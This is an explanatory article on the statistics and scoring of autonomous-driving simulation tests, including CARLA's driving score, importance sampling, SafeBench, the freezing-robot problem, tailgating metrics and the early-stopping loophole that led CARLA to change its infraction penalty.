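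CARLA evaluations commonly use three repeats. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) ran each route three times because the outcome varies with the seed. Three runs can show that results vary, but they give a poor estimate of how much. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it.

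Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, for example, compared their policy with a hand-written expert on the LAV benchmark, a set of CARLA routes. Over three runs, their policy averaged 99 with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert averaged 92 with a standard deviation of 9. The standard error of the seven-point difference is about five points, so these runs alone don't establish that the policy scores higher.

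Running 10,000 test episodes instead of 100 doesn't reveal how much crash rates vary between training runs. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* trained its reinforcement-learning baseline from one fixed seed, so its crash rates describe that one trained network. Another seed could produce a safer or more dangerous network. To compare training methods, a researcher has to train several policies with each method and treat each policy as one observation.

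### Gigaflow's three million kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their policy by self-play in a fast simulator called Gigaflow. They report that in a long test the policy drove an average of over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident. This is stricter than counting only police-reported crashes, but the distance is still more than three times the US figure for those crashes.

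For this test they placed 50 vehicles on a map, all controlled by the same policy, and ran each episode for ten minutes. They set every vehicle's preferences to prioritise safety and removed the random disturbances to steering and acceleration that they had used in training. As a safety margin, each vehicle perceived itself as 10 centimetres larger on each side than it was. The policy also made 15 decisions per second, compared with about three in training. The distance between incidents depends heavily on decision frequency, and the team's plot of the two uses a logarithmic distance scale that runs from 10 to 10 million kilometres.

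The paper gives the average but not the number of incidents behind it, the total distance tested or a confidence interval. The number of incidents would make a large difference:

| Incidents observed | Distance tested (million km) | 95% interval (million km per incident) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.54 to 118 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| 100 | 300 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The team could easily have observed many incidents. During training, Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving per hour on one eight-processor machine. Making decisions 4.5 times as often might reduce that to 1.6 million kilometres, but an incident would still occur about every two hours.

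The figure is therefore probably limited less by chance than by what the test left out. The sample is large enough to show that copies of this policy, all set to drive cautiously, almost never hit each other or leave these roads, but more kilometres of the same test wouldn't show how the policy copes with other conditions. The vehicles were all at least two metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no road users the size of a pedestrian, although training had included them. The simulator also supplied other vehicles' positions and speeds directly, so the policy never had to recognise anything in a camera image. When different software drove the surrounding cars, the same policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenarios, though the team attributed nearly all of them to the other traffic or to the starting positions.

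The average speed in the long test was also low, at about 20 km/h (three million kilometres in 17.5 years), while the US crash figure covers all kinds of road, including motorways.

At such low incident rates, simulator bugs can cause more incidents than the policy's mistakes do. The team found that extremely rare bugs caused most of the remaining incidents, and watched videos of crashes to find and fix the bugs. Most of the remaining departures from the road came from thin gaps in the map's road surface, some less than a millimetre wide.

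### Oversampling dangerous events

Most simulated kilometres are uneventful, so a tester can save time by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for it. This method is called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The tester counts each crash as *p*/*q* of a crash:

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{crash in episode }i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

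Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 real episodes, and the tester makes it happen in 1 of every 10 test episodes. Each crash after a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 test episodes there are about 100 cut-ins. If the policy crashes in 20 of them and in no other episodes, the raw collision rate is 2%, but the estimate for real traffic is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 crash in 50,000 episodes. Ordinary testing would need about a million episodes to observe 20 crashes.

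The saving depends on oversampling the situations in which the policy crashes. Episodes without a cut-in have a probability of 0.9 in the test and 0.9999 in reality, so a crash in one of them has a weight of 1.11. One such crash would add 0.0011 to the estimate, about 55 times as much as all 20 cut-in crashes together. The tester would then know that the policy has another problem, but would have only one crash from which to estimate how often it occurs.

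Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied the method to unsafe cut-ins. They started from statistics of how human drivers change lanes and skewed them towards risky cases, using a search procedure to find the most useful amount of skew. They estimated how often a modelled automated vehicle would have conflicts, crashes and injuries. The test was about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary driving, so 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging encounters as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving.

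That speed-up applies to one type of crash, a frontal collision after a cut-in, and to a model of a vehicle. It also relies on the lane-change statistics being accurate for rare and extreme manoeuvres, which have the least recorded data. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the statistics indicate, the estimated crash rate will be half what it should be, and more simulation won't correct the error.

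*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that the method also requires *q* to be above zero for every scenario that can occur in reality and can cause a crash. If the test never includes a cyclist, weighting the results can't account for crashes with cyclists. Even if *q* meets this condition, a type of failure with a tiny chance of being selected may never appear in a short test. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that with a strictly limited number of tests, the estimate may not converge to an accurate value.

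Long scenarios with many vehicles are even harder. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of every altered action, so small changes build up. If a tester makes each of 200 actions slightly more likely than in reality, so that each has a weight of 0.9, the episode's weight is 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or less than one billionth. A few episodes with much larger weights can then dominate the average. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a remedy, altering only the variables critical to safety and leaving the rest as they are in natural traffic.

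The driving test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) follows this approach by making one surrounding vehicle more aggressive while the others behave naturally. The test blends that vehicle's natural behaviour with a more dangerous version, which limits the weights. For example, if natural behaviour makes up a tenth of the blend, no single action can have a weight above 10. The calculation assumes that each surrounding vehicle's next action depends only on the current state of traffic.

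### Why a SafeBench collision rate isn't a road crash rate

Some benchmarks use dangerous scenarios without any correction. For *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) generated 3,140 scenarios in CARLA from eight common types of pre-crash situation, such as another car running a red light. They ran four driving policies through all of them and kept only the 2,352 scenarios in which at least two policies crashed. On these, the four policies had collision rates between 60% and 83%.

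These collision rates can't be converted into road crash rates because SafeBench doesn't estimate how often each scenario occurs on the road. The scenario selection also raises the rates. Every remaining scenario had already caused collisions for at least two of the four policies, so the policies' average collision rate would be at least 50% if repeat runs came out the same way. The reported average is 75%. Under the same assumption, it would have been roughly 56% to 62% if Xu and colleagues had kept all 3,140 scenarios.

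The ranking of policies in dangerous scenarios may not hold in ordinary driving either. SafeBench also gives each policy an overall score that combines ten metrics. Of the four policies, SAC scored highest in ordinary scenarios (0.833) and lowest in dangerous ones (0.497). PPO, which had the lowest collision rate in the dangerous scenarios, came third in the ordinary ones.

With 2,352 scenarios, each collision rate has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but the rate describes performance on this particular set of scenarios. The set is useful for finding situations that a policy handles badly. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that importance sampling can consistently underestimate risk when the system under test is complex, which gave them a reason not to rely on it.

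## How can an overly cautious policy score well?

A car that stays parked for a whole episode causes no collisions. It also covers no distance, and if the desired speed is 10 m/s, its signed speed deviation is −10 m/s, the lowest possible without reversing. Distance and speed deviation make the problem obvious, but a reader who sees only the share of episodes with a collision may not notice that a policy such as TIRL-SAC drives an average of 14 metres.

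Excess caution is harder to spot when it occurs in only a few places. Suppose a test has ten 3-kilometre routes, and one has a left turn with no traffic light across busy traffic. Policy A waits 5 seconds and takes the first safe gap. Policy B waits 65 seconds and lets ten safe gaps go by. Both drive at the desired speed of 10 m/s everywhere else.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
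| Total distance (km) | 30 | 30 |
| Average absolute speed deviation (m/s) | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Wait at the turn (s) | 5 | 65 |

Policy B has about the same speed deviation as a car that drove everywhere at 9.8 m/s. Passengers in that car would hardly notice the deviation, but a driver stuck behind policy B at the junction would certainly notice the wait. Sampling speed at equal distances would miss the wait entirely, as it did for the car at the red light.

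The hesitation is much easier to see when the test contains little else. In one experiment in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the ego vehicle heads north at 10 m/s through dense east–west traffic. One planner, which had to keep clear of every place the other vehicles might reach, slowed substantially and travelled the shortest distance of the planners compared. The paper's own planner has a setting for how long it enforces such constraints, and at high values it also brakes until the other driver's intention becomes clear.

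### Arriving after the danger has passed

A cautious policy can also avoid a collision by missing the event meant to test it. In a scripted left-turn test, an oncoming car sets off at a fixed time and speed to meet the ego vehicle at the junction. If the ego vehicle approaches more slowly than the designer expected, the oncoming car will have already passed through the junction. The tester records a drive without a collision, although the policy never had to decide whether to give way.

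In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of test fails. They divided each scenario into three stages. In the left-turn scenario, oncoming traffic has to approach, cross the ego vehicle's path within a metre of it, and then occupy the junction when the two are within three seconds of colliding. They tuned each test method to one IDM driver, then applied it to a more assertive driver and a more conservative one. With a conventional scripted method, the left-turn test completed an average of one stage out of three, so neither driver faced the intended conflict.

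To address this, Rong and colleagues use a controller that watches the ego vehicle and changes the speed, route or role of the other cars to keep the conflict possible. It completed all three stages with both drivers, in all six types of scenario. They first score whether the intended interaction happened, and only then how the policy responded. A tester without their controller can do the same by excluding drives in which the hazard never arose and reporting how many there were.

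### CARLA's driving score

CARLA's driving score combines progress and safety in a single number, so that a policy can't do well by neglecting either. For route *i*, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the percentage of the route that the car completes, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or traffic violation. The driving score is the average of their product over *n* routes:

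$$\text{driving score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_iP_i.$$

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes a route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6², or 36.

A parked car scores zero, but a car that drives half a route without an infraction and then stops permanently scores 50, the same as a car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) therefore examines the score's two components alongside the score, to tell whether a low result comes from lack of progress or from violations.

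### When stopping early pays

On long routes, the multiplied penalties produce a stranger result: a policy that drives badly can raise its score by giving up. Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out when. Let *L* be the length of the route in kilometres, *x* the fraction of it that the car drives, and *I* the average factor by which each kilometre shrinks the penalty. After *xL* kilometres, the penalty is about *I<sup>xL</sup>*, so

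$$\text{driving score}(x)\approx 100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

The factor *x* grows in proportion to the distance, while *I<sup>xL</sup>* shrinks exponentially. To find the peak, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{1}{x}+L\ln I=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}.$$

For their own policy, TransFuser++, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated a route length *L* of 10.295 km and a score multiplier *I* of 0.43 per kilometre, which is equivalent to hitting about 1.65 vehicles per kilometre. By the formula, the car would score highest by stopping after about 1.18 km, a fraction of 0.115 of the route. It would score 4.2 there, compared with 0.02 if it drove the whole route.

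The best stopping distance, −1/ln *I*, doesn't depend on route length. On Bench2Drive, where routes are only about 150 metres long, the same policy would reach its destination well before that distance. On a 10.3 km route, stopping early raises the score whenever *I* is below 0.907, which is equivalent to hitting about two vehicles per route.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the idea on CARLA's 20 long validation routes by setting the car's target speed to zero after about a kilometre. The figures are averages over three evaluations of the same policy:

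| | Drives on | Stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion (%) | 68.53 | 11.47 |
| Infraction penalty | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Driving score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

The score rose more than fivefold, although the policy had not learned to drive better. Stopping early raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73 for a version of the policy trained without data from the test town.

The formula gives a score of about 0.2 for a car that completes 68.53% of its route, but the measured score is 0.96. The formula spreads infractions evenly, whereas actual infractions cluster, so a few routes with few infractions can supply most of the average score.

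The trick also relies on a rule meant for cars that get stuck. If a car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, the simulator ends the route and moves on to the next, with no penalty for the shutdown itself. The policy can therefore stop, wait for the route to end, and keep the score it had when it stopped.

On the leaderboard's secret test routes, none of the entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues compared completed more than 18.1% of the distance on average. They infer that all the good entries stopped early, either deliberately or in effect. A policy that gets stuck behind an obstacle after a kilometre also has a low completion rate, so the scores don't show whether a policy stopped deliberately or couldn't continue.

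### How the scoring changed

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score, which penalizes the frequency of infractions instead of their total. If the car drives *d* kilometres and commits *n<sub>j</sub>* infractions of type *j*, each with penalty factor *p<sub>j</sub>*, then

$$I=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d},\qquad \text{normalised score}=R\times I\approx 100\,x\,I.$$

If the car commits infractions at a constant rate, *I* stays the same however far it drives, so the score rises linearly and is highest at the end of the route. To stop scores from rising overall, the team also made each penalty factor five times smaller, for example 0.12 instead of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Multiplying each policy's average completion by its average *I* gives roughly 4.8 for the policy that drives on and 2.1 for the one that stops early, reversing their original order. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) later adopted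 the normalised score for the long validation routes, because the ordinary score can fall as a policy completes more of the route at the same infraction rate.

CARLA chose a different remedy. From March 2025, version 2.1 of the leaderboard has used a new infraction penalty. In its notice of the change, CARLA explains that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route, which went "against the spirit of the leaderboard". CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new formula:

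$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_jn_j}.$$

Each infraction now adds a fixed amount *c<sub>j</sub>* to the denominator.

| Infraction | Version 2.0: multiply penalty by | Version 2.1: add to denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
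| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Exceeding a scenario's time limit | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving too slowly, per quarter of the route | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst |

If infractions add *k* to the denominator per kilometre, the expected score is roughly 100*x*/(1 + *kxL*). This score always increases with *x*, so a policy with a constant infraction rate no longer gains by stopping. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the change as strongly rewarding route completion. But the reward is small for a policy that crashes often. A car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre on a 10.3 km route would score about 4.9 after 1.18 km, 7.2 at the halfway point and 7.7 at the end, so the second half of the route adds half a point despite eight or nine more collisions.

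A policy can still raise its expected score by stopping if it recognises a dangerous place before it gets there. Suppose a car has completed 90% of its route without an infraction, and a difficult merge lies ahead. The car scores 90 if it stops, 100 if it merges safely and finishes, and 59 if it hits one vehicle and then finishes. Stopping gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a collision is above 24%. The threshold was 25% under the old rule, so the new formula barely changes this choice.

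### The freezing robot

A planner that wasn't designed to maximize its score may also stop for too long because of how it predicts other people's movements. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*, their study of a robot moving through crowds. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops even though a usable path exists.

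Uncertainty about where people will move is part of the cause. A simple predictor models each person's velocity as roughly constant, and the range of places where the person might be grows with every second of prediction. If a pedestrian's speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s (one standard deviation), their position four seconds from now is uncertain by two metres, and the range that contains it 95% of the time is about eight metres long. In a crowd, these ranges soon overlap and cover all the free space.

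*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect prediction of each person would not be enough to stop a robot from being overly cautious. If people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and it predicts that they will continue exactly as they are, it finds no gap and has to go round them or stop. In reality people make room for each other, and would probably make room for the robot. A planner that predicts people's paths separately from its own can't take this into account. Trautman therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly, giving a higher probability to combinations in which they avoid each other.

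He tested the method in a busy university cafeteria, over 488 runs that also included other planners and human operators. With nearly one person per square metre, the version that also allowed for people's possible destinations did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its caution was unsafe because, when the planner found no clear path, it often made large evasive manoeuvres. In one run it hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

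Road users can also exploit a car that always gives way. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, warn that pedestrians will learn to step out in front of such a vehicle every time. They instead gave a small one-passenger vehicle a strategy based on the game of chicken, in which the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. In the game's solution, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so the pedestrian has a reason to give way sometimes.

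In their experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of the real vehicle, and pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. The conditions were artificial, since the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, participants had to take small steps, and a human on board could stop the vehicle at any time. Under the best-fitting model, participants would give up only three seconds to avoid a collision or near-contact. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yields for comparison, so it doesn't show how much time the strategy saves. However, three participants deliberately forced an emergency stop and said they would have been less aggressive without the human ready to stop the vehicle.

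A simulated pedestrian that follows a fixed path can't learn to take advantage of the car in this way. A policy that always yields may therefore lose little time in simulation but much more on a real street where pedestrians have learned that the car will yield.

### Two cautious drivers

Vehicles stall more often when each waits for the other. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) compared several assumptions that two small vehicles could make about each other. When each expected the other to take a contested gap, both held back, and stalls rose by an average of 0.21 per run. On clockwise courses, stalls rose from 0 to 0.42 per run and progress fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Contacts with the course's cones also appeared to fall, but the paper doesn't count this as a safety benefit, since a stopped vehicle can't hit a cone. When each vehicle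 assumed the other would act in the worst possible way, stalls on anticlockwise courses rose from 0.08 to 0.42 per run.

Sisask and colleagues found similar standoffs in CARLA. They trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and these policies became blocked in 17% of the test scenarios. In one typical case, the ego vehicle pulled out to pass a car while another vehicle approached. Both braked in time but never moved again. In other cases, the ego vehicle stopped halfway through a tight turn although it had room to finish, possibly because the policy had not encountered such turns in training.

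One of their policies looks good if judged only by vehicle collisions. On the test routes of CARLA's first leaderboard, it hit 0.02 vehicles per kilometre, against 0.07 for Gigaflow, the self-play policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. But it became blocked 0.14 times per kilometre, while Gigaflow was never blocked. The collision rates are imprecise because the policy had only 15 vehicle collisions across three sets of routes. Its driving score was 29, against Gigaflow's 93, partly because of the blocking and partly because it often ran red lights and stop signs.

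Sisask and colleagues list too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one reason for their policies' failures. In self-play, every other driver has had the same training and may help resolve a standoff, whereas CARLA's cars follow their own rules. Trautman's cafeteria robot had the opposite problem and froze when its planner assumed too little cooperation.

### Timeouts and penalties for slowness

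The simplest remedy is a time limit. A car that waits too long at a junction then fails to finish, and its route completion falls. The limit has to be fairly tight to work. In the ten-route example, policy B takes 365 seconds on the route with the left turn and policy A takes 305, so a ten-minute limit would affect neither.

CARLA's leaderboard also sets a four-minute limit on scenarios that can block the ego vehicle indefinitely, after which the simulator clears the way and applies a penalty. The tester can then see how the policy handles the rest of the route. The 180-second rule for inactive cars ends the route instead. Unless the tester reports how often this happens, as Sisask and colleagues do, the completion rate doesn't distinguish a blocked car from one that ran out of time.

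Minimum-speed penalties target slow driving. Each time the ego vehicle completes a quarter of the route, CARLA compares its speed with that of nearby vehicles and penalizes it if it was too slow. A car in a slow queue is therefore not penalized. However, the early-stopping policy would also escape the penalty, because a car that stops for good after 11% of the route never reaches the first check. Averaging speed over a whole quarter, which is about 2.5 km on the long routes, can also hide a single long wait.

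Any such penalty also determines how delay is weighed against danger. Under version 2.1, a car that completes a route without other infractions but gets the maximum penalty for low speed in all four quarters scores 38, while one that keeps up with traffic but hits two vehicles scores 42. The four-minute limit raises the same problem. A car that waits until the limit and then finishes the route scores 71, while one that forces its way through and hits one vehicle scores 59. Assuming that the car finishes either way, forcing its way through has the higher expected score unless the chance of a collision is above 69%, a risk no sensible driver would accept to save four minutes.

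Bench2Drive's newer protocol avoids this trade-off by leaving slow driving out of the driving score, so readers also have to check the efficiency metric.

### When slow driving is right

Driving slowly can be the right response to uncertainty. A driver who can't tell whether a cyclist is about to pull out should slow down, and may never find out whether it was necessary. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) tested slowing under uncertainty with a policy that assigns probabilities to four target speeds: 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h. One version drove at the most likely speed, and the other at the average of the four, weighted by their probabilities. If the policy gave a 60% probability to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, the first version would aim for 29 km/h and the second for about 17.

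Averaging reduced collisions with vehicles by about a third, from 1.25 to 0.83 per kilometre, while both versions completed 88% of their routes. The driving score rose from 40 to 50. Each figure is an average over three training runs with three evaluations each. Jaeger and colleagues don't report travel times for this comparison, so it isn't clear how much delay averaging added. But a tester who looked only at deviation from 29 km/h would probably have preferred the version without averaging, which hit more vehicles.

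Rong and colleagues inspected how three learned policies drove at junctions. Two avoided collisions by swerving, while PlanT 2.0 stopped safely, waited until the way was clear and then continued. The researchers regarded only the last as a proper solution.

A tester can distinguish prudent from excessive caution by changing the hazard and checking whether the car's speed changes too. For example, if a car slows beside a parked van that could hide a pedestrian, the tester can rerun the scene without the van. A prudent policy should then drive faster. If the car stays just as slow, it wasn't slowing because of the van.

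Another approach is to change the speed and see whether the danger changes, as Jaeger and colleagues in effect did. If a faster version of the same policy crashes more often, the slow driving was useful. If collisions and near misses stay the same over a large enough test, the slow driving was probably unnecessary, at least in that traffic.

To check whether a car was right to refuse a gap at a junction, a tester can save the simulator's state at the moment of refusal and rerun it many times with the car forced to go, varying the other drivers' speed and reactions within realistic limits. If the crossing often ends in a collision, the refusal was right. If 300 crossings produce no collisions, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 1% per crossing, which is still far too high for a manoeuvre that a car makes several times a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about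 30,000 reruns without a collision. The tester also has to check how hard the other cars braked, because the policy shouldn't take a gap that is safe only if another driver makes an emergency stop.

Comparing the policy with human drivers is easier. If most drivers accept six-second gaps at a junction and the policy refuses twelve-second gaps, it's holding up traffic by local standards. That alone doesn't make the policy wrong, since human drivers sometimes misjudge gaps and crash, and the policy may have a worse view of the road or need longer to accelerate. But if the reruns also show that the twelve-second gaps were safe, the wait is hard to defend.

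## How can an overly aggressive policy score well?

An aggressive policy can score well if its risks seldom turn into collisions during the test. Suppose the ego vehicle tailgates another car, following 5 metres behind at the desired speed of 15 m/s. As long as the car ahead doesn't brake, the ego vehicle covers the full distance with zero speed deviation and no collisions, the same results it would get by following 30 metres behind.

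If the leader brakes hard and the follower then brakes equally hard, both need the same distance to stop. But the follower continues at 15 m/s while it reacts, so with a one-second reaction time it needs a gap of 15 metres and crashes if the gap is only 5 metres. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², for example, the 5-metre gap shrinks to 2 metres during the reaction. The follower is then 6 m/s faster than the leader and hits it a third of a second later.

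More generally, if both cars start at speed *v*, the follower reacts after *t<sub>r</sub>* seconds, and its braking *b<sub>F</sub>* is no stronger than the leader's braking *b<sub>L</sub>*, the gap it needs is

$$g_{\min}=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_F}-\frac{1}{b_L}\right).$$

The first term is the distance covered while reacting, and the second is the difference between the two stopping distances.

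A simulated policy can react much faster than a person. If it receives the exact position and speed of the car ahead ten times a second, it may start braking after 0.1 seconds. At 15 m/s, it would then need a gap of only 1.5 metres if both cars brake equally hard, so it could tailgate at 5 metres without a collision even in a test with hard braking. On a real road, detecting the braking takes longer and cars don't all brake equally well. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower manages only 5 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 7.9 metres even with the 0.1-second reaction.

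Many tests contain little hard braking. If the vehicle ahead brakes this hard once every 200 kilometres on average, a test of 100 one-kilometre episodes has a 61% chance of containing no such event. Without one, the tailgater would have the same collision rate as a careful driver.

### Time headway

Time headway is the bumper-to-bumper gap divided by the follower's speed, and a low value indicates tailgating even if no crash occurs. The tailgater's headway is 0.33 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the car 30 metres back. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower can stop in time only if its headway is at least as long as its reaction time.

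The second part of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* collects reference values for headway. Human drivers on highways average 1.42 seconds, and about 2.5% of their headways are below half a second. Driving manuals recommend 3 seconds, while German traffic law treats anything below 0.9 seconds as endangering others.

People often tailgate, so a policy trained to imitate them could learn to do the same. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) analysed 745,540 frames of aerial recordings of one car following another on an expressway in Nanjing. For each frame, it calculated what would happen if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower braked equally hard after a one-second reaction time. In 14.7% of frames, the follower would hit the leader, at a median closing speed of 5.4 m/s. The 14.7% figure isn't a crash probability,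 because leaders rarely brake that hard and one persistent tailgater can account for hundreds of frames.

A policy can have a safe average headway and still follow dangerously closely at times. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorted 10,080 vehicles from drone recordings of highways into cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, using time headway and how quickly each car was closing on the one ahead. It then trained a policy for each style and let it control all the vehicles in a simulation. The cautious and normal policies had a median headway of around 2 seconds. The aggressive policy's median was below 2 seconds, and it spent more of its driving at short headways. The share of driving time below 0.9 seconds would probably distinguish such policies better than the median. The evidence for the aggressive style is thin, since only seven of the 10,080 vehicles were in that group.

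Speed and distance are also poor measures of how often a car changes lanes. In a simulation in *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025), an aggressive driver changed lanes about 12 times in 500 seconds, compared with three times for an ordinary driver, but drove less than 2% faster. Its presence also made the ordinary driver change lanes more often, which wouldn't appear in any metric calculated only for the aggressive car.

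### Self-play with and without human data

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* compares a hasty policy with a calmer one that has the same goal. Both learned to drive by self-play over 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. They received a reward of +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

The calmer version was also penalized for departing from human driving. The team trained a separate network to imitate a small set of human drives, then penalized the policy whenever its probabilities for the next action differed from that network's.

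The results below come from log replay on 10,000 scenarios that the team had kept out of training.

| | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Route progress (%) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Average episode length (steps of 0.1 s) | 38 | 64 |
| Error along the direction of travel (m) | 13.33 | 5.56 |
| Error across the direction of travel (m) | 2.39 | 1.27 |
| Episodes with an at-fault collision (%) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
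| At-fault impacts with a delta-v above 15 mph (%) | 23.3 | 2.0 |
| Largest delta-v (m/s) | 14.80 | 7.36 |

The 0.6% at-fault rate is for the version in the severity analysis. The paper reports 0.7% for the version whose path errors appear here, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

Both versions make almost full progress, but the one without human data finishes in 3.8 seconds instead of 6.4. Route progress can't reflect this difference because the simulator removes a car once it reaches its destination, and its progress then counts as 100%. The difference does appear in the error along the direction of travel, which measures how far ahead of or behind the recorded human the car is along the route. The error across the direction of travel measures how far the car strays to the side. The version without human data mostly follows the human's route, but at a very different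 pace. The team's videos show it driving very fast and swerving around other vehicles.

Speed deviation would have shown that the policy drove too fast if the desired speed had been the recorded human's speed. A fixed desired speed could have given the policy a better score instead. On a 60-metre route, a car that finishes in 3.8 seconds averages 15.8 m/s, and one that finishes in 6.4 seconds averages 9.4 m/s. If the desired speed were 15 m/s, the faster car would be 0.8 m/s above it and the slower car 5.6 m/s below it.

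The paper's overall score, the share of drives completed without a collision or off-road event, was also almost the same for both versions, at 0.967 without human data and 0.968 with 30 minutes of it. The hasty version, which used no human data, had more collisions of all kinds (2.7% vs. 2.0%) but left the road less often (0.6% vs. 1.4%), so the differences nearly cancelled out.

### Delta-v and the severity of a crash

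Delta-v is the change in a vehicle's velocity caused by an impact, and researchers use it as a proxy for the risk of injury to the people inside. When vehicle *i* hits vehicle *j*, the paper calculates it as

$$\Delta v_i=\frac{m_j}{m_i+m_j}\,(1+e)\,u,$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>j</sub>* are the masses, *u* is the speed at which the vehicles approach each other along the line between their centres, and *e*, set to 0.1, describes how much they bounce apart.

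A car that hits a stationary car of the same mass at 10 m/s has a delta-v of 5.5 m/s. If it hits a lorry ten times as heavy, its delta-v is 10 m/s. The tailgater that hit its leader with a closing speed of 6 m/s would have a delta-v of 3.3 m/s, or about 7 mph. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above a delta-v of 15 mph (6.7 m/s), which for two cars of equal mass means a closing speed of about 12 m/s.

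The ego vehicle's delta-v is a poor measure of the danger to a pedestrian. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram person at 10 m/s, the car's delta-v is only 0.5 m/s, while the person's is 10.5 m/s. Testers who include pedestrians and cyclists should therefore also calculate delta-v for the person hit.

The versions with and without human data had similar shares of light impacts among their collisions. The share above 5 mph was 61.6% without human data and 56.9% with it. Severe impacts differed much more, making up 23.3% of collisions without human data and 2.0% with it. Average delta-v reflects little of this difference, at 2.10 and 1.78 m/s respectively.

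Those percentages are based on few severe impacts. The paper lists 213 and 62 at-fault collisions, but 2.0% of 62 isn't a whole number. All the published percentages would fit totals of 86 and 51 collisions, so the team may have left out impacts with no measurable delta-v. In that case, there would have been 20 severe impacts without human data and one with it. A 20-to-1 split is very unlikely to be chance, but the 2.0% figure is imprecise because it is based on a single crash.

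The hasty version's collision rate was about three and a half times the other version's, but this metric doesn't measure how severe the collisions were or how the policy drove the rest of the time. It also understates the difference in risk over time. The hasty version spends less time on the road in each episode, so it causes about six times as many collisions per hour of driving.

The evidence on driving style is weaker than the evidence on severity. The team reports from watching videos that the version with human data keeps longer following distances, avoids cutting in and yields at junctions. They don't count cut-ins or report time headways, so readers can't check how large these differences are.

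### Why discounted reward favours haste

Nobody told the hasty version to hurry. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The policy learns to maximize

$$\sum_t \gamma^{\,t} r_t,$$

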